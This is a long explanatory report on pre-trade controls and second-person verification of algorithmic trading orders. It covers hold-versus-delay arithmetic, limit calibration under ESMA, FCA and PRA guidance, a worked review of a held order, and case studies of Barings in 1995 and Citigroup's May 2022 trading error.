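Orders don't arrive evenly, though. If a fifth of the held orders, or 40, came in the first half hour, two reviewers would finish 15 of them in that time. They would need another 50 minutes to clear the rest, even if no more arrived, and by then the prices the algorithms had used would be long out of date. To keep up in that first half hour, the firm would need at least six reviewers, most of whom would have little to do by mid-morning.

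A firm can change the number of holds more easily than the number of staff. Cutting the share of orders held from 0.5% to 0.1% reduces the work to 40 reviews, or less than three hours. The firm can also let some orders expire if nobody reviews them in time, but it should never release them automatically, because orders would then go through unreviewed on a busy morning. The FCA's 2025 review found a similar problem in market-abuse surveillance, where a few staff at some firms had to handle many alerts.

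### When a hold is worth the delay

Holding an order for review is worthwhile if the losses this prevents are, on average, greater than the cost of the delay. The figures below are illustrative, and a firm should replace them with its own.

Suppose a $50 million order has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. An error would cost $1.5 million, and a reviewer would catch it 80% of the time, although real detection rates may be lower. Review would then save an expected $120 (0.0001 × $1.5 million × 0.8). Delaying the order would cost $5,000 if the cost is 0.01% of its value, and the reviewer's four minutes would add a few dollars.

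Holding this order is worth the $5,000 only if the chance of error exceeds $5,000 ÷ ($1.5 million × 0.8), which is roughly 0.4%, or 1 in 240. The firm should therefore hold it only if there is some reason to think this order is about 40 times as likely to be wrong as the average one.

The order's size has no effect on this result. In the example, an error loses 3% of the order's value and a delay costs 0.01% of it. Holding a $5 million order with the same percentages would save $12 and cost $500, and the threshold would still be about 0.4%. Size is a good reason for a hold only if larger orders are more likely to be wrong or lose a larger percentage when they are. Orders that are large relative to the stock's daily volume often do lose a larger percentage, since they move the price further.

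The cost of delay is probably the least certain input. With daily volatility of 2%, a price typically moves by about 0.18% in four minutes, but it's as likely to move in the firm's favour as against it unless the algorithm can predict the direction. A cost of 0.01% assumes that the algorithm predicts slightly better than chance. For an execution algorithm that has all day to complete a fund manager's purchase, the cost might be a tenth of that, which would lower the threshold to about 1 in 2,400. For a program that trades on signals lasting a few seconds, a four-minute hold would usually make the order pointless, so the firm would do better to reject it automatically.

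A firm gains more by holding orders that are unusual for the algorithm that sent them than by holding every large order. An index fund's algorithm may send $50 million orders every Friday, all of them correct. If another algorithm has never sent an order above $2 million, a $15 million order from it deserves more suspicion. Suppose a firm sends 40,000 orders a day and 1 in 10,000 is wrong, which makes four errors a day. If it held 200 orders a day at random, it would find an error about once every 50 days. If it used a test for unusual orders, and the 200 it held included two of the four errors, each held order would have a 1% chance of being wrong, and holding them would save more money than it cost.

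An algorithm's history isn't always a good guide to what it should be doing. A new algorithm has no history, so the firm has to start from its test results and its mandate. If an algorithm's orders grow by a few per cent each week, they may never look unusual compared with the previous week's, which is one reason to also keep a fixed ceiling.

This arithmetic leaves out rare extreme losses and harm to other people. A firm with $200 million of capital can't average a $300 million loss against the savings from quicker trading, because it would be out of business before those savings could make up for the loss. Other investors may also lose money. When Merrill's orders drove Anadarko to one cent, the exchanges cancelled all trades at or below $87.56. An investor who had sold at $88 during the fall would have been left with that price, more than $2 below where the stock had been trading. The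 arithmetic omits that loss because the firm doesn't pay it.

The objection is right about extreme orders, and it justifies an absolute ceiling on size, position and expected impact, whatever the calculated benefit of individual holds. It is a weaker argument for reviewing every large order. At a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, holding every $50 million order would be worth the cost only if the average error did at least $62.5 million of damage, which is more than the order is worth. A runaway algorithm might do that much, but a limit on the running total would stop it sooner than a person reviewing the parent order. A hard block also costs much less than routine review because it delays only the few orders that exceed the ceiling.

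### Setting, testing and revising the limits

ESMA expects each firm to have its own method for calibrating limits, supported by documented reasons and quantitative data. The method should take account of the type of algorithm, the instruments and venues, the firm's risk tolerance, and current prices, liquidity and volatility. It should also cover all the trading signals the algorithm may act on. ESMA specifically mentions signals from machine-learning systems, where past orders may be a poor guide to what the algorithm could send next.

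A firm can begin by applying different limits to several months of past orders and comparing the number each limit would have held with the number its staff can review. Next, it can plant errors in copies of those orders, such as an extra zero, a price in pence instead of pounds, a basket sent twice or a loop, and count how many each limit catches. For instance, a limit more than ten times an algorithm's usual order will miss an extra zero on that order. In its 2018 report, the FCA criticises firms that apply the same limits to many clients or algorithms without considering their expected activity, because those limits are often far above normal trading.

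ESMA requires firms to test a control before first using it and after any major change to an algorithm that contains it. Firms must also test a control after an incident suggesting that it isn't working, or after a major change in market conditions. ESMA considers it good practice to test after every recalibration and to watch how the new limits perform once they are live.

The firm should then count how often each limit triggers, as ESMA expects, and record what happened to the orders it stopped. If reviewers release every order that a limit holds, the limit is probably too low. If a limit never triggers, it may be too high, or the algorithm may have behaved well, and the planted errors help to show which. Some firms in the FCA's 2018 report also had alerts at 50% and 80% of a limit, which warn staff before trading has to stop. The FCA praised firms whose trading, risk, compliance and other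 staff met regularly to review breaches and the reasons for each change.

ESMA suggests that firms measure the impact of their orders during the day, where feasible, and adjust their limits as conditions change. However, an algorithm stuck in a loop adds to a stock's trading volume, so a limit tied to the current day's volume would loosen as the fault continued. Firms can avoid this by basing the limit on earlier days' volume. They can also let the system tighten limits automatically but require a person to loosen them.

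Firms sometimes have good reason to raise a limit for a short time, for example when an index changes its members and funds must trade unusual quantities on one afternoon. The FCA warns that if the procedure for raising a limit is too slow, firms may set their limits permanently high to avoid using it. The FCA favours letting certain authorised traders adjust specific limits within a range that the risk function agrees in advance. ESMA wants the compliance function to be involved too when firms change hard blocks, so risk and compliance should both agree the range.

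A firm should make sure that temporary increases expire, although ESMA does not say they must. The request should name the algorithm, the stock, the new limit, the reason and when the old limit returns, and the system should restore the old limit automatically. Suppose the London firm raises its hard block from £15 million to £25 million for an index change on Friday afternoon, and on Monday morning an extra zero turns a £2 million order into a £20 million one. If the increase expired at Friday's close, the old limit will stop the order. If the increase is still in place, the only check left will be the firm's own rule that a second person must check anything above £10 million.

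## Carrying out a second verification, step by step

The London firm's policy is to hold any order above £10 million until a second person has checked it. Suppose that person is a risk analyst, who has to find out what the order is, whether anyone wanted it and whether the firm allows it, while the price keeps moving. Regulators require some of the steps in the table, and published guidance supports others. The steps marked as suggestions and the sequence follow from the two-person principle.

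| Step | Who acts | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold the order and identify the algorithm, its owner and the limit breached | The system | Suggestion, using data that the European Commission and the PRA expect firms to have |
| 2. Recompute quantity, price, currency and total value from a source the trader did not use | Risk analyst | Suggestion |
| 3. Compare the order with the mandate, the instruction or hedge, positions, liquidity and restrictions | Risk analyst, with help from compliance and the desk | Suggestion |
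| 4. Release, reduce or reject the order, or suspend the algorithm | Risk analyst | Suggestion; the PRA expects a procedure for stopping and restarting algorithms |
| 5. If a hard block stopped the order, authorise an exception for that order only | Designated individual | European Commission, Article 15(6) |
| 6. Record the reasons | Analyst and designated individual | Good practice according to FMSB |
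| 7. Update the price and run the automatic tests again | The system | Suggestion |

### Identifying and recomputing the order

Firms must be able to trace every order they send to a venue back to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, so the system should have these details before the order leaves. The other information the analyst needs on screen can come from two inventories that the PRA expects banks to keep. The first lists each algorithm's unique identifier, its owner, any restrictions and the scope of its approval by region, asset class, instrument, desk and portfolio. The second lists the risk each control is meant to reduce, so an analyst who sees that an order breached a market impact limit, for example, knows to look at liquidity first.

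FMSB recommends giving supervisors the information they need to review an alert and telling them what action the firm expects, such as approving or escalating it. This recommendation is for supervisors on the trading side, but a risk analyst needs the same information and instructions.

Next, the analyst works out the order's quantity, price, currency and total value without relying on the order ticket. The quantity should come from the client's original message or the fund manager's entry in the portfolio system. The price should come from a different data supplier than the algorithm's, because a frozen feed would give both the same outdated price. The exchange's description of the security gives the currency and unit, which matters in London because many shares are priced in pence rather than pounds.

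If the analyst has to call the client, the phone number should come from the firm's own records. An open question, such as "How many shares do you want to buy?", is better than "You wanted 2 million, didn't you?", which a busy person may agree with without checking.

### Comparing the order with what the firm knows

The mandate is usually the quickest comparison, because the analyst only has to check that it covers the order's instrument and market.

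The analyst then looks for the reason for the order. A client's order should match an instruction. A hedge, a trade to offset the risk of an existing position, should be the same size as that position and in the opposite direction. If the firm has sold 500,000 shares that it does not yet own, the hedge must be a purchase, and selling another 500,000 would double the risk. An order from an investment decision algorithm follows no instruction, but the analyst can compare it with the firm's description of the algorithm's strategy, which the PRA expects the people who oversee the trading to be able to understand.

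Positions must be current, because an overnight figure leaves out that morning's trades. The European Commission requires firms to be able to calculate their exposure in real time. Firms must also reconcile their own logs with those of venues, brokers and clearing members, in real time if these parties supply the data that quickly. The analyst should use the reconciled figure and add any orders that are still trading.

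To check liquidity, the analyst needs the order's share of daily volume, the estimated price impact and the time left to trade. Finally, the analyst compares the order with trading restrictions, such as a list of companies whose shares the firm may not trade because it holds confidential information about them.

### Who can answer which question

| Function | Questions it is best placed to answer |
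|---|---|
| Risk management | Are the quantity and value right? What will the firm own afterwards? Could it bear the loss if the order is wrong? Can the market absorb the order? |
| Compliance | Is the stock restricted? May this client or desk trade it? Could the order look like manipulation? |
| Trading desk | Why does the algorithm want this order now? Which position does it hedge? What would be lost by waiting? |

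Only the desk can explain what an algorithm is meant to do, but the analyst still needs evidence for that explanation. If a trader says the order is a hedge, the analyst should ask which position it hedges and look that position up.

The system can compare each held order with the restricted list and alert a compliance officer only when it finds a match. The officer may then have to refuse the order without telling the trader why, because the reason could be an unannounced takeover.

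FMSB suggests that larger firms have a separate team carry out first reviews and pass difficult cases to a supervisor. It also says that the pay of people who take on supervisors' tasks should not depend on the revenue of the business they support. An analyst whose bonus rises with a desk's profits has a reason to release the desk's orders.

### Making and recording the decision

If all the comparisons agree and no hard block applies, the analyst releases the order. If the order needs to be smaller, it is safer for the analyst to reject it and for the trader to enter a replacement, which the analyst then checks. An analyst who types in a smaller quantity has made a new order that nobody else has checked.

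Rejecting the order is enough when the fault affects only that order, as with a mistyped quantity. If the algorithm is reading a frozen price, its next order will also be wrong and may be small enough to avoid a hold, so the analyst should suspend the algorithm. Suspension can leave a position unhedged, and child orders already at the venue may keep trading unless someone cancels them. The PRA therefore expects banks to decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders, what to consider before stopping or restarting an algorithm, and who may restart it.

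When a hard block has stopped the order, the designated individual should see the analyst's findings and any remaining doubts along with the request for approval.

FMSB recommends designing supervisory checks so that internal audit can examine them, which may mean asking supervisors to explain their approvals in writing. It also suggests quality reviews of both whether the supervisor followed the procedure and whether they reached the right decision. A reviewer can't judge the decision from a ticked box, so the record needs to include the figures, where each came from, who decided and why.

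### A worked example

At 10:42 one morning, the London firm's system holds an order to buy shares in an engineering company.

| Field | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Order | Buy 2,000,000 shares by the close, paying no more than £6.10 |
| Value | £12 million at the current price of £6.00 |
| Limit breached | The £10 million review threshold; the order is below the £15 million hard block |
| Algorithm | E-14, an execution algorithm approved for UK shares; its owner is the head of electronic execution |
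| Size in the market | 10% of average daily volume, which is 20 million shares |
| Estimated price move | About 0.6% |
| Instruction | Link to the fund manager's entry in the portfolio system |
| Fund's current holding | 800,000 shares: 700,000 at the open and 100,000 bought since |
| Restrictions | No match |
| Deadline | The system rejects the order at 11:02 |

The analyst sees on the screen that the algorithm is allowed to trade the stock, the price is right and the market can probably absorb the order. The analyst then opens the fund manager's entry and finds an instruction to raise the holding *to* 2 million shares. The trader has entered that target as the quantity to buy, so the fund would end the day with 2.8 million shares, 40% more than the manager wanted.

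The analyst asks the trader whether any other order in the stock is still trading. The trader says no, and the firm's order records confirm this. The analyst then calls the fund manager and asks how many shares the fund should own at the end of the day. The manager says 2 million. The analyst subtracts the 800,000 shares the fund already owns and gets 1.2 million. Subtracting the overnight holding of 700,000 instead would have given the wrong answer, 1.3 million.

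The analyst rejects the order and the trader enters a new one for 1.2 million shares. At £7.2 million, it is below the threshold for review but still triggers the soft block's warning. Because it replaces a rejected order, the analyst checks it anyway. The record reads:

> The system held order 4471 (buy 2,000,000 shares) at 10:42 because it exceeded the £10 million review limit. I rejected it at 10:50. The fund manager's instruction of 09:15 is to hold 2,000,000 shares in total. The fund owns 800,000, which agrees with the broker's records, so the correct purchase is 1,200,000. The fund manager confirmed this by telephone at 10:49. The trader entered replacement order 4476 at 10:52. I checked it and released it at 10:54, with the share price at £6.02. The order breached no hard block and needed no exception. I have reported a near-miss.

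The near-miss report matters because other traders may be misreading the same field. The Senior Supervisors Group encourages firms to report near-misses even when they lose no money, so that they can correct a weakness before it does harm. Here the remedy might be an entry screen where the trader enters the target and the system calculates the purchase.

If the manager had wanted 3.5 million shares in total, the correct order would have been for 2.7 million, worth £16.2 million. The hard block would have stopped it, and the analyst would have needed the designated individual's authorisation. The record would then also include that individual's name, the reason for the exception and when the permission lapsed.

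### Price risk during a hold

The typical price move during a hold is approximately:

typical move ≈ daily volatility × √(minutes held ÷ minutes in the trading session)

A US trading session lasts 390 minutes. With daily volatility of 2%, a ten-minute hold exposes the order to a typical price move of 2% × √(10 ÷ 390), or about 0.32%. On a $50 million order, that is $160,000 in either direction. Because of the square root, a hold four times as long doubles the figure. The formula assumes that prices are equally volatile all day, so it understates the risk near the open, when prices usually move more.

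The $160,000 measures how much the result may vary. The average cost of a hold is much smaller, at only $5,000 for four minutes in the earlier example. A firm can accept variation that evens out over many orders, but a client with a single order may be less willing to accept it.

The figure also assumes that the whole order would have traded immediately. If an algorithm instead spreads the $50 million evenly over four hours and speeds up slightly after a ten-minute hold to finish on time, the hold typically changes the cost by only about $19,000. This is because most of the order would have traded after those ten minutes anyway. In the worked example, the price rose by 2p during the 12-minute hold. At an even pace, the algorithm would have bought about 41,000 of the 1.2 million shares in that time, so the delay cost the fund less than £1,000 if the price then stayed at £6.02.

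Hedges are more urgent. If the $50 million order was meant to offset an existing position, the firm carries the full risk of that position until the order trades. The analyst should therefore check hedges first, starting with whether the position exists. Without that check, traders will soon label other orders as hedges to get them verified sooner.

### Repricing before release

By the time the analyst releases an order, its price and value are out of date. Suppose the system holds an order for 2,490,000 shares at £6.00, worth £14.94 million. If the price rises to £6.03 during the hold, the order is worth £15.01 million, which exceeds the hard block, and the analyst no longer has the authority to release it.

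Price limits can also become unsuitable when the share price moves. A trader who was willing to pay up to £6.05 when the shares cost £6.00 may not want to pay that much once they have fallen to £5.90. If the shares have risen to £6.10, an order with the old limit will remain unfilled at the venue. The trader can change a limit he chose, but only the client or fund manager can raise one that they set.

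The firm's limits may have changed too, since the European Commission requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits for different price and liquidity levels. The system should therefore update the price, recalculate the trade's value and rerun every automatic test just before releasing the order. It can also cancel the approval, for example after two minutes or if the price moves by more than 0.5%. If an investment decision algorithm generated the order, the system should also check that the algorithm would still generate it.

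### Approval by head office

Requiring head office to approve large orders slows the check. If the London office holds a £12 million order at the 8 a.m. open and the approver in New York starts work at 9 a.m., the order usually waits until 2 p.m. in London. At 2% daily volatility, the price typically moves about 1.7% over those six hours, or about £200,000 on this order. A firm that wants approval from outside the local office needs an approver in each time zone where it trades.

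Second verification also needs cover for absences. The European Commission requires firms' continuity plans to deal with staff being unavailable, and FMSB recommends a handover between a supervisor and their delegate around any planned absence. FMSB warns that a junior delegate may end up supervising their own work. The supervisor remains accountable after delegating and should find out afterwards what happened.

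Head office may not have the legal authority to release a blocked order. Article 15(6) requires authorisation by a designated individual "of the investment firm". An executive of the New York parent who has no role in the London company probably doesn't qualify. The group can give that executive a veto, but someone designated by the London company still has to authorise the release.

Head office's distance from the facts is harder to fix. It usually sees a summary written by the people who want the approval, while a local analyst can open the original instruction and question the trader. Head office may know more about the group as a whole, such as that its Paris and New York companies already own a lot of the same stock. So it is better placed to decide whether the group can take on another £12 million of exposure than whether the order is correct.

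A firm can also keep head office informed without requiring its approval. The Senior Supervisors Group describes "break glass" procedures for emergency or unusual actions, which automatically notify others when used. If every exception to a hard block sent such a notice to group risk management, head office could intervene without delaying each order.

### Barings, 1995

The collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, shows what can happen when head office approves requests without checking the facts behind them. The trader at fault was human, and the London head office was approving transfers of money rather than orders. Nick Leeson, who ran Barings' futures business in Singapore, was allowed to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. His purchases on one exchange were supposed to match his sales on the other, leaving little risk. Instead, he made large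 unauthorised bets and hid the losses in account 88888.

Futures exchanges require traders to deposit money, called margin, as security against losses. As Leeson's losses grew, he needed more margin, and most of it came from London. The Bank of England's inquiry published its findings in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised them for Parliament the same day. He said that London had sent the money without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with any known trading position (Hansard, 1995). Barings appeared to be lending its clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and its managers did not ask why.

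*Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the inquiry's report at length, describes suspicious requests for money from Singapore. They were usually for a round sum in dollars, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. The inquiry considered it impossible that the two would need the same amount on most days. In February 1995, a settlements clerk from London found that staff in Singapore knew the total they needed and made up the individual figures to match it.

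A check is of little use if payments continue despite the checker's serious doubts. A treasury manager at Barings in London recalled his department saying "this cannot be right", and the group treasurer distrusted the figures enough to visit Singapore twice that month. But he put them down to poor bookkeeping, and the bank kept paying.

London could have tested the requests by applying the Singapore exchange's margin rules to the positions Leeson had reported. *Not Just One Man* points out that this would have shown he was asking for far more than those positions required. Records from Singapore alone were not enough, because Leeson also ran the back office, which recorded and settled trades. But London also received a margin file that still contained information about account 88888.

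An earlier check might have saved Barings. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that the hidden losses were just over £200 million at the end of 1994, when the group's recorded capital was about £350 million. Two months later the losses had reached £827 million, and the money sent to Singapore was twice the group's capital. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reports that investigators in Singapore also concluded that the collapse might have been averted if executives had acted on the warning signs.

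One of those warnings came from the Singapore exchange. On 11 January 1995 it wrote to Barings about a margin shortfall of roughly $116 million in account 88888, and asked why nobody had been able to explain it while Leeson was away. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager who handled the complaint, sent no copy to the heads of operations in London and let Leeson draft the reply.

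## The Citigroup trading error of May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion by typing the right number into the wrong box. An algorithm then carried out part of the order. The UK's two financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, investigated in parallel, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024). The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected, but there were failures in the checks between the trader and the algorithm and in the monitoring afterwards.

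### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader worked on the Delta 1 desk, which sells products that track the price of shares or an index. A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which covers companies in many countries. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the desk needed to sell shares as a hedge. The trader planned to start by selling $58 million of European shares.

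Traders could build such a basket with a spreadsheet tool, but it wasn't working that morning. The trader instead chose a ready-made European index in PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE accepted either a value in dollars or a number of index units. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units, each worth $7,684.40, and PTE produced orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

The trader then checked the total, but only in a field that multiplied the number of units by a benchmark price, normally the previous day's close from an external data feed. The feed was unavailable, so PTE used −1 as the price and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million, and the minus sign may have seemed natural on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

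### The warnings and the final confirmation

At 08:56, PTE opened a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. Reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The PRA counted 65 warnings about hard blocks, mixed in with the soft ones.

One soft block applied to the whole basket and warned of any total above $100 million. It was triggered, but the missing data prevented PTE from displaying the basket's value, so the message showed only that the value could not be found. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read this message.

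The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. PTE's hard blocks, which applied to single stocks worth more than $2 billion or orders of more than 200 million shares, stopped 58 of the 349 orders.

The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, the final confirmation. It correctly showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining 291 orders, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell.

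| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader intends to sell | – | $58 million |
| The trader creates a basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader confirms | 291 | $196 billion |
| The electronic trading system does not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm receives | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspend during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
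| Orders remain free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm sells | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |
| Citigroup loses | – | $48 million |

The sums for suspended and remaining orders fall $1.4 billion short of the $189 billion, possibly because the algorithm had already sold that much.

The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm limited the damage because it spreads an order over the day according to when the stock usually trades. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, it sold less than 1% of what it had received. An algorithm designed to trade immediately could have sold far more.

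Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The Nordic markets fell further. Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, which gives the Finnish exchange's account, reports falls of about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the falls in European indices, but Nasdaq analysed the Nordic markets and identified Citigroup as the largest seller and the party that triggered the event.

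### Why two monitoring teams did not stop it

The Algorithmic Service Desk usually monitored orders from Citigroup's own trading desks and could release suspended ones. It was understaffed, and the firm had failed to fill a vacancy there for a year. Because of planned leave, it handed its duties that morning to the Electronic Execution desk, which normally monitored clients' orders. The handover took place at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared.

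The covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. Its screen showed that they all came from the same desk and trader, but the covering desk escalated none of them. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched newswires for the cause. They did not learn that Citigroup was responsible until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

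The second team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, independently monitored for signs of disorderly markets. According to the PRA, the team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team missed most of the order's value. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation. When nobody replied, it waited four hours before following up.

The first team already had 284 alerts and did not act on them, so more would not have helped. The second team needed the alerts that its software had hidden. A single message with the trader's name and the combined value of the orders would have served both teams better.

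The trader found the error at 09:07 while using the desk's risk system to check a placeholder that a junior colleague had entered for the client's trade. The system should have shown exposure equivalent to owning $1.075 billion of shares. Instead, it showed a short position of $800 million, which would lose money if prices rose, and the position was growing quickly.

The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, more than three minutes after first opening the risk system. An alert at 08:57 could have prevented most of the loss, and a cancellation control that worked at the first attempt would also have helped.

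Nasdaq had trouble finding anyone at Citigroup who could explain the fall. The person registered as head of trading no longer held that job. Nasdaq learned the reason about an hour after the cancellation, and only because it had contacted Citigroup.

### Which automatic controls would have worked

A hard block on the basket's total value was the most important missing control. Citigroup's New York Delta 1 desk had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but Citigroup never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the whole basket before any of it reached the algorithm.

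This assumes the block could have calculated the total despite the missing data. It probably could, since the final confirmation added up the individual orders correctly. But a firm shouldn't rely on that, and its system should reject any basket it cannot value.

A $4 billion limit is also loose for a desk that wants to sell $58 million. If the trader had intended to sell only $500,000 of the same index and made the same mistake, the basket would have been worth about $3.8 billion, and the New York limit would not have blocked it.

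The London desk had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume (ADV), but only for orders that bypassed Citigroup's algorithms. Orders sent to the algorithms triggered only a soft warning, at 30% of ADV. Both regulators concluded that the 95% block would have stopped every order in the basket. It would also have been a useful backup to the basket limit, because it did not depend on the missing price.

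The $2 billion limit on each stock was too high to protect the market. Citigroup later cut it to $250 million. If that lower limit had applied on 2 May, the 291 orders that got past the hard blocks could have totalled at most $73 billion instead of $196 billion, though even $73 billion is more than 1,000 times the intended sale.

Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had set the limit at 5% in 2015, then raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile. Nobody reviewed the limit again until after the error. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

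The PRA believes that a 5% limit would have greatly reduced the sales, although neither regulator estimates by how much. The limit would probably have helped most in the Nordic markets, where whole indices fell by more than 5%. But it could not have prevented the incident, because it takes effect only after prices have moved.

A better pop-up might also have stopped the trader. If PTE had put the basket's total value at the top and required the trader to retype it, the mistake would have been hard to miss. Retyping the quantity would not have helped, because 58 million was the number the trader had in mind.

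### Whether a second person would have caught it

The trader could override every soft warning and give the final confirmation alone. Nasdaq Helsinki's disciplinary committee said that internal controls are inadequate if one trader can bypass consecutive warnings. The UK regulators focused on the missing hard blocks and poor monitoring, and did not say that a second person should have approved the order.

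If Citigroup had required a second person to verify the order, and that person had looked at the same field as the trader, they would have seen the 58 million they expected. The quantity box beside it also showed 58,000,000, so the two figures would have seemed to support each other. Both people would have relied on the same missing feed, so the second signature would have made the order look safer without reducing the risk.

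An independent calculation would have exposed the error immediately. Multiplying 58 million units by the index price of $7,684.40 gives about $446 billion, close to the regulators' figure. The checker could also have compared the basket with the client's trade, which gave Citigroup an exposure of $1.075 billion. A hedge for part of that exposure should not have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

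If Citigroup had required a second check on orders above $100 million but taken the value from the faulty field, the system would have valued the order at $58 million and let it pass without sending it to the checker. Both the rule for holding orders and the checker therefore need an independent total.

A second person might also have noticed the $196 billion on the final confirmation, because they would not have come to it straight after clicking through hundreds of warnings and would have had no reason to hurry. But the trader missed the figure, so a second person might have missed it too. A suitable checker might have been hard to find, since it was a bank holiday and one of the monitoring teams was already relying on cover.

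The delay would have cost little, because the algorithm had the rest of the day to trade. At the earlier illustrative rate for such orders, holding $58 million for four minutes would cost about $580. But Citigroup would also have had to hold many correct orders, so a hard block on the basket would have been better protection. A hard block also would not have required anyone to be available or to read the right field.

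The FCA stresses that this order was a mistake, but notes that a basket limit also reduces the risk of someone abusing the system to commit a crime. The soft warnings offered no such protection, because a dishonest trader could have overridden them just as easily.

### Earlier warnings

Citigroup had known about weaknesses in its controls for years. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its size limit. Staff on the Electronic Execution desk noticed the rejected buy order, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares of it with no price limit. They didn't see the rejected sell order until the closing auction had ended.

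The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring system had not linked the two orders, and the trader had not told the desk about them, so the people who resubmitted the purchase did not know what it was for.

In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. They warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market, and judged only 66% of the controls they tested to be effective. In October, the firm's compliance risk team found that managers of the share-trading business were not monitoring overrides and did not always verify changes to limits.

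A month later, a Delta 1 trader dismissed a PTE pop-up about price limits and sent a hedging basket to the algorithm. The warning was correct, because a software change had applied limits meant only for clients' orders. Citigroup suffered a minor loss. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People tend to stop reading warnings they see often, which may partly explain why another trader clicked through the warning in May 2022.

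Citigroup also had poor control over changes to the limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value allowed in CitiQuote, a system that gives clients prices for equity derivatives, without the required approval from Citigroup's e-Trading Risk and Compliance Council. The traders did not know they needed approval. Thirty-one of the changes were increases. CitiQuote played no part in the May 2022 error, but the changes show that requiring approval is of little use if the system accepts changes without it.

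Citigroup had a more technical failure in May 2021. It had disabled some checks that it considered redundant, and a software bug also turned off the control that should have stopped duplicate orders. Its system generated more than a million child orders in one stock, at about 600 a second, before staff cancelled the parent order. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who had received no alerts because the control that would have produced them was off.

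An audit in November 2020 found that the Electronic Execution desk's automated pre-trade checks and the monitoring of their alerts were working effectively. The PRA accepts that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff identified. But the PRA had repeatedly told the firm that its controls fell short, including in November 2021, less than six months before the error.

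### Repairs and penalties

Citigroup made its most urgent fixes within 11 days. On 5 May, it cut the hard block for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. It returned the price-move limit to 5% on 5 or 6 May (regulators give different dates). On 13 May, it added the $4 billion basket block and extended the 95% ADV block to orders going to its algorithms.

In July 2022, the PRA ordered an independent review. The reviewer concluded that these changes would help prevent a similar incident, but criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. Nobody had followed an order through all of them to see what happened after a trader overrode a soft warning.

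On 22 May 2024, the UK regulators announced fines totalling about £61.6 million. The FCA imposed £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for early settlement. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks that had used PTE since May 2013, when New York introduced its basket block. London's failure to copy that block therefore made the fine larger. The FCA started with 15% of £480.8 million and took off 45%, mainly to reflect Citigroup's repairs, its cooperation and the PRA's separate penalty.

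Two days later, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, announced in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) that it had fined Citigroup's German subsidiary €12,975,000 for lacking effective limits and failing to prevent mistaken orders. Sims and Hübner reported that this was the largest penalty BaFin's consumer protection division had ever imposed. The subsidiary was fined even though, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for ‘Fat Finger’ Trades* (2024), it had outsourced its monitoring. Together, the UK and German fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice what Citigroup lost on the trades.

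The exchanges imposed much smaller penalties. Nasdaq Stockholm fined Citigroup SEK 6 million, and Nasdaq Helsinki reprimanded the bank and fined it €350,000. The Helsinki committee gave little credit for the repairs, which it said Citigroup had been obliged to make.

In Switzerland, Citigroup sold shares worth about CHF 108 million by mistake and paid a fine of CHF 500,000. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes a Citigroup spokesperson describing the incident as an individual error that the firm identified and corrected within minutes. That description is accurate but omits that the trader who made the error was also the one who corrected it.

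After the crash, ESMA (2024) launched a review by EU supervisors of other firms' pre-trade controls, which was finished by July 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had such controls but applied and governed them in different ways, not always robustly. ESMA promised guidance and published its briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026.

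## How often a second reader catches an error, and how to measure it

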